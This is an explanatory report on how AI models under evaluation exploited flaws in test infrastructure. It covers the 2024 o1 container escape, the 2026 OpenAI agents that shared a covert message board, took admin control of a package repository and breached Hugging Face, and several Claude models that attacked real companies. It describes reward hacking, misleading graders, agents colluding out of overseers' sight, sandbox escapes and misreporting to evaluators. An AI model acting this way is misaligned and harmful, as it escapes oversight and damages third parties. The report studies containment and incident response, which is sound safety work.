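# Handling vulnerabilities that AI models discover in their own evaluation infrastructure

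## What evaluation infrastructure is and what kinds of flaw models find in it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test them too. Many of these tests now go well beyond questions and answers and have the model work as an agent. It gets a goal and some tools, runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours. Evaluation infrastructure consists of the software that gives the model its task, the computer and network it uses, and the system that scores the outcome.

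In this report, a flaw in evaluation infrastructure is any defect that a model under test can use, whether a bug, a wrong setting or a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. Models have found and used such flaws since at least 2024. At first they used them to get answers they were supposed to work out themselves, and by 2026 they were using them to break into the computers of companies that had no part in the test. Whoever runs the test then has a security problem (what to shut down and whom to warn) and a measurement problem (how far to trust the score and what the incident shows about the model).

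### One run from start to finish

Cybersecurity tests are often capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a large, demanding benchmark with a similar format. Its 898 tasks are built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. It is a good example partly because OpenAI was running it when its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

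At the start of a run, the model receives the source code of a vulnerable program, an input that triggers a known vulnerability, a description of that vulnerability and the files needed to run the program. It must turn these into a working attack. By default the researchers withhold the patch, because a real attacker often wouldn't have it.

A language model alone only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it the task and tools, passes on its actions and collects the result. When the model writes a tool call, such as a request to run a command or open a file, the harness has the request carried out and returns the output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this software into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs, records and grades many attempts. "Harness" on its own covers both.

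The commands run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the harness stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI classifies isolation along three axes, and a sandbox can be strong on one but weak on another. The axes are which tools the model may call, how well the sandbox protects the host (the machine or cluster it runs on), and what the model can reach over the network.

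Few sandboxes are completely sealed. An agent that writes code needs software packages, which normally come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI (2026) hosted its own package repository, which fetched and stored packages for the agents and was meant to be their only network route. The sandbox must be able to reach a shared service like this, and the service must be able to reach the internet, so a defect in the service can open a connection that the sandbox is meant to prevent.

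The target is a separate machine or container (a partition within a host that behaves like a small computer). In ExploitGym, the model gets limited access to the target, and it cannot legitimately use that access to reach the flag, which is freshly generated. The scope is the set of systems a tester is authorised to touch and actions it is authorised to take. Scope is especially important in a cyber test because the prompt tells the model to break into something, and a neighbouring server can look much like the target from inside the sandbox.

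The last component is the scorer, the program or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Wang and colleagues use two stages. A program checks the flag, then a second AI agent reads the transcript, which records the model's reasoning, actions and results, to judge whether the attack really used the vulnerability supplied. A model can capture the flag through an easier bug and still fail. By this stricter measure, with two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. The second stage can catch attacks that used the wrong bug, but the tested model could mislead the judge, which reads material that the model produced. OpenAI found in its August 2026 technical report that its models had sometimes tried to mislead automated graders in this way.

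### Why safeguards come off during testing

Developers surround a released model with protections: classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and standing instructions to stay within bounds. A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do, and a run that a classifier cuts off halfway gives little evidence of that. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, by arrangement with the developers. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), gave the models internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Evaluations differ in how much protection they remove. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training.

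Once those protections are gone, the sandbox, the network rules and the people watching are most of what keeps a model told to hack from attacking other people's computers. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". AISI adds that containment should hold even when the model tests its boundaries.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym, first with the light prompts it uses in research and then with the harness and standing instructions of its commercial coding product. With the product setup, the rate could fall to less than one per cent of its level under the research prompts. These figures are preliminary, cover a single benchmark, and come from the company whose models caused the breach. Still, a hundredfold difference is hard to attribute to noise,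 and it suggests that a test environment relies on containment far more than a product does.

It also suggests that labs remove more safeguards than the measurement requires. Classifiers have to be removed because they block the skill being tested, but labs could still tell the model which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks its models would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said this.

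### Reward hacking

In the main published cases, the model was still trying to complete the task it had been given. Researchers call the general pattern reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which targets the measurement itself, from specification gaming, the broader habit of meeting the letter of an instruction while missing its purpose.

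The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, including shortcuts as well as honest solutions. Thaman gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. Because everything after initial training differed between the two, the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the higher rate.

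Evaluators often use the word "cheating", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is built, making the measurement invalid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to the goal. The two definitions usually cover the same runs, but not always. For example, a model asked to exploit a particular bug might instead crash the target, which invalidates the measurement even though the model touched no other machine. A model might also go out of scope by attacking a stranger's server but gain nothing from it, so the score is unaffected.

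It can also be unclear how a task is meant to be solved. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged that its solution served the customer better than the expected answer would have. OpenAI acknowledges a related difficulty in training, where acceptable shortcuts are hard to distinguish from unacceptable ones because an efficient shortcut is often exactly what a user wants.

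### Five kinds of flaw

The flaws in the published cases fall into five kinds.

- A scorer that accepts wrong work: CAISI found models overwhelming a server until it stopped responding, when the task was to make it fail through a specific vulnerability and the scorer checked only that it had failed.
- An answer left within reach: on another CAISI test, agents discovered a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.
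- A misconfiguration, meaning a wrong setting with no defect in the software: Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access while the test machines, run by an outside partner, had a live connection.
- A vulnerability in the lab's own systems: an agent in training at OpenAI had to recreate a software library without seeing it, used a defect in the set-up to get at the original, and copied it.
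- A vulnerability in another company's product: OpenAI's models reached the internet through a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, in the package repository.

The kinds of flaw differ in who can fix them and who is at risk in the meantime. A bad scorer or a leaked answer makes test results unreliable, and the people who maintain the test can usually fix it. An open connection can expose people outside the lab even when every program is working as designed. The lab cannot properly fix a vulnerability in a commercial product, and every other customer running the same version is also vulnerable.

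Scoring flaws are common. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report an automated audit that found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. How often models successfully exploit such flaws depends heavily on the benchmark. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 4.8 per cent of logs on the benchmark with the crashing servers and in 0.3 per cent on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Both figures are lower bounds, and unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

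### What a model does with a flaw

How serious an episode is depends on what the model does about the flaw, not only on the kind of flaw. The model can notice the flaw, report it, use it inside the sandbox, or use it to reach other systems.

Noticing a flaw can be harmless. AISI asked an agent to explore its own sandbox and find out what it could, and the agent uncovered an information leak. It used traces in the network settings, security certificates and elsewhere to identify the institute by name, infer the operator's full name and work out part of the cloud set-up.

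Reporting means telling the people in charge, ideally before doing anything else. AISI has tested something weaker by asking models after a run whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. According to AISI, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. A model can also stop without reporting. One of Anthropic's research models broke off an attack once it concluded that the target was real, which is the better choice, but Anthropic learned of the run only when it later reviewed its transcripts.

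In a typical reward hack, the model exploits a flaw inside the sandbox, and the damage is limited to the score. For example, one of Thaman's tasks asked for certain entries from a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model came across a grader file that contained the answers and copied them out in two calls.

A model that reaches other systems can harm third parties. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model wrote and ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, though AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less carefully built system.

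### The o1 case of 2024

The earliest well-known episode also began with a broken task. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the safety document that accompanied its o1-preview and o1-mini models in September 2024, describes a capture-the-flag attempt by a version of o1-preview that had not yet had its final safety training. The target container should have been running on the test network, but a bug in the evaluation infrastructure kept it from starting.

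The model could not connect to the target, so it searched the network for it. It found a management interface that controlled all the containers on the host and that a misconfiguration had left exposed. It used this interface to find the broken target and briefly tried to work out why the target would not start. When that failed, it launched a new copy of the target, modified to reveal the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

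OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expected of its models. It also saw key elements of power seeking and instrumental convergence in the episode. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals tend to call for the same means, such as resources and access. The model had met an obstacle, acquired more access than the task gave it, and used that access to finish.

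Both parts seem fair. The model left its sandbox for the host, so the case belongs with those that reach other systems. But OpenAI had not relied on the partition between container and host for security, and says its infrastructure stayed secure as designed. The episode required an open interface and an unsolvable task, but not much hacking skill. Given twelve tries at each task, the final version of o1-preview solved 43 per cent of high-school challenges and 7.3 per cent of professional ones, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. In its December system card for the finished o1, OpenAI (2024) reported no reward hacking of this kind on its cyber tasks.

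Unsolvable tasks are common enough that Anthropic advises evaluators to treat a score of zero over many attempts as a probable sign of a faulty task. Such tasks turned up again in 2026, with far more capable models and on a far larger scale. In July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

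## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, from the first alert to the final reports

OpenAI staff encountered the same misbehaviour three times before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One team saw it in late May 2026, on-call responders traced an alert to it on June 27, and the security team repaired the damage it had done on July 5 and 6. Nearly all the evidence about how OpenAI handled those weeks comes from its August 26 technical report. Outside researchers also examined the incident, but they studied what the agents did, almost entirely from July 7 onwards. Times below are in UTC.

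### The signals of May

The package repository at the centre of the case was Artifactory, made by JFrog. During a training run on May 8, an agent got a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to make the repository fetch the files. It failed, but wrote a file to the repository while trying.

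Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone were using the repository as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

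By May 26 agents had also found a vulnerability that let them reach the internet through the repository. Around then an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that the rules forbade. So someone at the company knew about both parts of the later escape six weeks before it happened. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board.

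Agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts two months before they broke into the company's servers in July. On May 13, an agent with web access took a Hugging Face user's credential, which was already exposed online, and used it to search for a missing file. On May 26, agents found six more credentials and used them to set up a repository and a web relay on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity is connected to the July intrusion.

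OpenAI continued training models and began work on a new, "highly persistent" one on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August at the Black Hat security conference. The new model had access to the repository and the messages earlier models had left in it. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the model behind most of the July intrusion was trained while the message board and the internet route were open.

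### June 26 and 27: the run continues

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used a vulnerability in how the repository renews credentials to turn their ordinary access into administrator access. They created their own administrator accounts and installed add-ons that could run commands on the repository.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because something in the research environment was scanning for open network ports. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the repository both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

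OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps it is that a test that tells models to hack will set off security alerts, so an alert traced to the test can look like a sign that the test is working. But ExploitGym does not include a message board between isolated agents or an attack on the lab's own package repository. The responders may not have known how serious the compromise was, since OpenAI first mentions evidence of the administrator access in its account of the July 5 investigation.

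As a result of the decision, agents ran their first commands through the add-ons on June 29, two days after the alert. This gave them control of the repository software until the service collapsed.

The technical report covers the June 27 decision in three sentences and leaves it out of the table of key events at the end. The decision is also missing from the 16-entry timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the report, and from Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk. Yet it is among the most important facts in the record for understanding how the incident could have gone differently.

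### July 4 to 8: repair, restart and a new way out

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the repository and it stopped responding. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and the responders restoring the service found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and the add-ons. They now knew that somebody had gained administrator control of the repository, and opened a security incident at 19:50.

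The team took the compromised repository offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened. Over the two days, OpenAI also withdrew the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It reported the vulnerability to JFrog on July 6 and let the cyber evaluations resume on July 7.

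The team handled this competently as a server compromise. It closed the hole it had found, kept the evidence and told the vendor within a day or so. But the leaders in charge did not know that the agents had been cooperating through the server, so they had no reason to ask whether the agents would try again. Rebuilding the repository wiped the agents' message board. Willison's timeline lists this among the repairs, whereas OpenAI calls it a side effect. The difference matters because anyone who deleted the messages on purpose would have known that the agents were exchanging them.

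The repository still linked the sandboxes to the internet, and the benchmark still contained 198 tasks, more than a fifth of the total, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI had monitors that check models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write before acting) for misconduct, but it still did not run them on the evaluations involved. In its account of the restart, OpenAI does not say who approved it or what they checked first.

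The repair seemed to hold for a day or so. Around midday on July 6, the rebuilt repository rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. But at 00:06 on July 8, agents reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. By that afternoon they also had a new message board that did not need the shared credential OpenAI had withdrawn.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and it started further batches on July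 10 and 11, some of which found the board and joined in. Eleven days passed between the first successful connection to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to act.

### July 9 to 16: the intrusion and Hugging Face's response

On July 9 the agents took over an unsecured application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. On July 10 one agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they gave write access to the platform, and posted them to the board.

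The agents found two vulnerabilities in how Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload. Early on Saturday, July 11, they used one to make a server reveal its configuration, including credentials. At 16:07 that day, they used the other to run their first command on a production server. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services.

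A misconfiguration at Hugging Face made the spread much easier. A shared internal account had full administrator rights because of an old provisioning error, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's own report. By July 13 the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used a stolen key to propose a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached the released software.

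Hugging Face's systems detected much of this activity, but its staff were slow to learn of it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sift security logs and connect related signals. Later accounts are less favorable and differ on what failed. According to noze's summary, several security tools produced signals, but nothing raised their priority or connected them during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the system connected the signals correctly but failed to alert the on-call team. In either account, the weak point was getting a person to look at the signals. Hugging Face's listed repairs include alerting that reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

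The security team cut the agents' network access on Monday, July 13. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 that day, nearly 58 hours after they first stole server credentials. Hugging Face then closed the two vulnerabilities, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. The responders could not tell the benchmark code the agents had scattered from real malicious software, so starting again from clean copies was safer than trying to separate the two.

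The logs held more than 17,000 actions, too many to read by hand, so the responders turned to commercial AI models for help working out what had happened. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

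On July 16, Hugging Face published its disclosure, told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It had concluded that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model was responsible or who was running it.

### July 17 to 29: OpenAI connects the two investigations

OpenAI read the disclosure as a Hugging Face customer and contacted the company on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own agents were still active and had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems.

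The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials belonging to the package repository. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI's event table shows that in those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some belonging to the monitoring tool itself, and broke out of the repository's container onto the machine running it. At 17:00 they were replacing parts of the live evaluation. OpenAI nonetheless describes the shutdown as happening "shortly after" it investigated the alert. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Had that rule existed and covered this alert, the runs would have stopped at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

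The clean-up continued into July 20. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. They blocked ExploitGym from launching, cut outbound network access for the research sandboxes, and removed the package repository from that environment.

OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. The agents had been storing files in an account on another company's service, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to have the credentials revoked, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. The two companies had been investigating the same event, and Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package repository.

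OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible, in a statement that included praise from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, for the collaboration. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that one day earlier, OpenAI had described pausing a different, unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. So OpenAI had been willing to pause a model over an escape with apparently much smaller consequences.

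Shutting down the models took longer than shutting down the evaluation. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all work with the family of research models behind the intrusion had ended, and it locked away their weights, the files that make up a trained model. OpenAI says all training and use of the main model ended on July 25. On July 29, ten days after the alert, staff found one more version from the same family still in light use and shut it down too. OpenAI evidently did not know where every copy was running, which a lab needs to know to withdraw a model quickly.

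### How the accounts changed

Details of the incident became public in stages. After OpenAI's first statement, AI executives pressed the company for details, and on July 24 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a technical report would follow once the review was complete. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on July 27 and described the attack in far more detail than OpenAI had. OpenAI added short updates on July 28 and 29, gave its Black Hat talk on August 5, and published the full report three weeks later.

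The largest omission from OpenAI's July 21 statement is everything that happened before July 7. OpenAI described models that escaped from a "highly isolated environment" during a test, but did not mention the message board, the administrator-level compromise of June 26 or the outage. A reader in July could reasonably have thought the escape was a complete surprise. According to the August account, the escape was at least the third time that agents had seriously misused the same repository, and the second time in two weeks that they had defeated its protections.

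OpenAI also wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is correct for the July 19 alert, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. But OpenAI left out that its alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and that only Hugging Face's reply on July 20 confirmed the connection. On July 29, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the date of OpenAI's discovery as an open question.

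Other details also changed over time. The first statement mentioned one zero-day in the package repository. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), a note on Hugging Face's timeline of the same name, points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with eight vulnerabilities. Some of the eight may have come out of OpenAI's review afterwards, so the number doesn't show how many the agents used. The model described on July 21 as an "even more capable pre-release model" was described a week later as a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, and in August as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 28 OpenAI also acknowledged that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and in August it disclosed that a third model had taken part in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems.

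The companies describe the damage to Hugging Face somewhat differently. OpenAI first wrote that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five datasets as the only customer content the attacker reached, apparently containing benchmark tasks and solutions. OpenAI's August report also describes four downloads of private code repositories. These are not customer content, so the downloads do not contradict Hugging Face's summary, but they make the intrusion look worse than the "limited set of internal datasets" and "several credentials" reported on July 16. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to the source code, while OpenAI describes agents modifying a private repository before somebody closed the proposal and deleted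 the branch. Perhaps the reviewers meant that no change survived.

The Hugging Face and OpenAI timelines differ on when the attacker began running commands in the Modal customer's application, and the difference remains unexplained. According to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the attacker was running commands there with full privileges from 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI's table lists the first command at 08:30 and full privileges at 11:34. Hugging Face used logs it recovered from the application, while OpenAI used its own records, which may have missed the earliest activity. The gap doesn't change the order of events, but it is a reason to treat times given to the minute with some caution.

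The accounts also differ on who attacked and why. On July 16 Hugging Face referred to the attacker's "agents", but in the summary of its July 27 timeline it referred to "the agent" and inferred that the aim was to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found some 700 participants and concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. An investigator who has only a log of an attacker's actions can misjudge the motive even after reconstructing those actions in great detail.

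### Where a different decision could have stopped it

The earliest opportunity to intervene was in late May. If the team that saw the message board had got the repository closed to such use, the persistent model would have begun training on June 11 without a board to read or an internet route to learn from. Closing the repository could have prevented more than any later step, but its effect is also the hardest to be sure of, because OpenAI found that models had improvised ways to communicate elsewhere in training too.

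Stopping the run on June 27 would probably have achieved less on its own than it seems. It would have kept the agents from running commands in the repository two days later and avoided the outage. But the evaluations did stop a week afterwards, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A stop in June would have prevented the July intrusion only if somebody had used the time to ask why isolated agents were communicating with each other.

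The decision to restart on July 7 therefore mattered most. On July 20 OpenAI removed the repository from the research sandboxes and blocked their outbound access, which took less than a day or so once it saw the need. It could have done the same on July 6. That would have delayed the cyber evaluations, perhaps for a long time, since many tasks need software packages. The responders who had linked the June 27 alert to the message board had information that should have made the delay look acceptable, but the leaders handling the July repair did not have it.

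After July 7, only detection could have helped. OpenAI reports that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI obtained this result after the fact, when it knew what to look for. Hugging Face could not have prevented the escape, but it could have avoided much of the weekend's damage if a responder had looked at the alerts on Saturday evening.

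OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it uses "should" instead of "could" and adds that weaknesses in responding to early warnings and escalating them contributed to the incident. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has not published individual judgements on the June 27 advice or the July 7 restart, and says it is still reviewing how its practices shaped the response.

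Outside critics have raised broader concerns. Forlini wrote that if OpenAI was fully unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them responsibly is in doubt. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. Both wrote weeks before the August report described the June 27 decision, so they could not take it into account. The most relevant outside advice came from a post-mortem that Lee co-wrote for security executives in late July. It recommends that every AI agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorized in advance to shut it down. The post-mortem drew on Hugging Face's experience, but its advice applies at least as well to OpenAI's on-call staff on June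 27.

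## Incidents reported by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others

OpenAI's models needed a zero-day to reach the internet. In the incidents that other organisations disclosed over the following weeks, the models already had a connection, which someone had left open by mistake or provided on purpose. These escapes are less impressive as hacking, but they also mean that an ordinary mistake in setting up a test can be enough to expose people outside the test to attack.

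### Anthropic's first search

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching transcripts of its own cyber evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found possible cases the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. On July 27 it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. It published an account on July 30.

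The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them involved a break-in. Four of the six were runs of the same test and affected the same company, while the other two each affected a different organisation. The earliest break-in dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins either, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

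### How the models got out, and what they did

In each case the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic accurately writes that its models, unlike OpenAI's, went online "via an open path", though the path was more open in some of the three incidents than in others. Claude Opus 4.7 worked in a container with a direct internet connection. Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, according to a fuller assessment published in September (Anthropic, 2026). An unreleased research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had internet access. A tester who checked only the model's own machine might have missed that last route. Anthropic now says that carefully validating every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

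Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data, retrieved chat histories and deleted an account, stopping only when it lost access. In July, Anthropic had reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data, but not the deletion.

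Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get it installed on the fictional company's systems. Registering an account took most of the session. The model tried and failed to find a way to pay for a phone number, then eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, less than an hour after it was published. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The package's code would have run on any computer that installed it, and the damage stayed small largely because PyPI reacted quickly.

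The test environment automatically shut down target machines after 24 hours, so the research model lost its target halfway through its work. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets for a replacement and mistook neighbouring machines for ones meant for other contestants. It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic first reported in its September assessment that the model had entered several neighbouring systems, but corrected this to one on September 10.

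According to Anthropic, the three models used weak passwords, services that required no login and other basic weaknesses in the systems they reached. None of them needed an unknown vulnerability there either. In July, the company called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. By September, after experiments on why the models acted as they did, it had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness also contributed. It still regards the open connection as the immediate cause.

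### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its search had not covered. Among them was a fourth incident: in January 2026, an early Claude Opus 4.6 model had also broken into an outside system.

Anthropic says it relied on an "agentic search", carried out by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed the whole set of runs that included the January incident. The incident was therefore overlooked because the search didn't cover its transcript, not because someone read the transcript and wrongly judged it harmless. This kind of error is hard to guard against because Anthropic was searching the tests it believed could have been online, and it was investigating because it had been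 wrong about which tests were online.

The fourth incident also exposed a flaw in Anthropic's software. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. This made the task impossible, so the model tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it found the same route to the internet that the research model later used, and entered a third party's machine. It gained administrator access there, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

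A working abort command might well have prevented this. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to stop first, unlike the o1-preview model that lost its target in 2024.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included everything from the company's Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents (helper agents that a model starts). This time Anthropic first scanned the text for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, instead of starting with a list of tests that might have been online. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed.

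The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, particularly because the first stage did not depend on anyone's beliefs about how the tests were set up. But four known cases are a small test of a search this size, and Anthropic's wording does not exclude milder incidents. The second stage also relied on an AI reviewer's judgement. Anthropic found that a different Claude-based monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

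### Irregular and the company that turned out to exist

All four incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, whose clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which CyberScoop dates to August 14, focuses on the test that involved a real company. Irregular designed the test to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a firm's production database. Its engineers invented a name for the firm. They usually check that invented names do not belong to real companies or websites, but in this case they missed a little-known domain.

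The shared name would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but with internet access it gave models a reason to single out one real company. Irregular says several different models did so. The company's site lacked several common security practices, and Irregular says it was easy for most leading models to exploit. When Anthropic studied the Opus 4.7 runs, it found signs of earlier visitors, including a user account with "ctf" in its name. It suspects that other AI agents left them.

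One of the visitors may have been an OpenAI model. On July 29, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about a case. OpenAI (2026) wrote on August 4 that the model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI stressed that this involved no zero-day and no sophisticated sandbox escape. It has not published the run's date or the model's name. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* gives July 29 as the date of the incident, but that was the day OpenAI heard about it.

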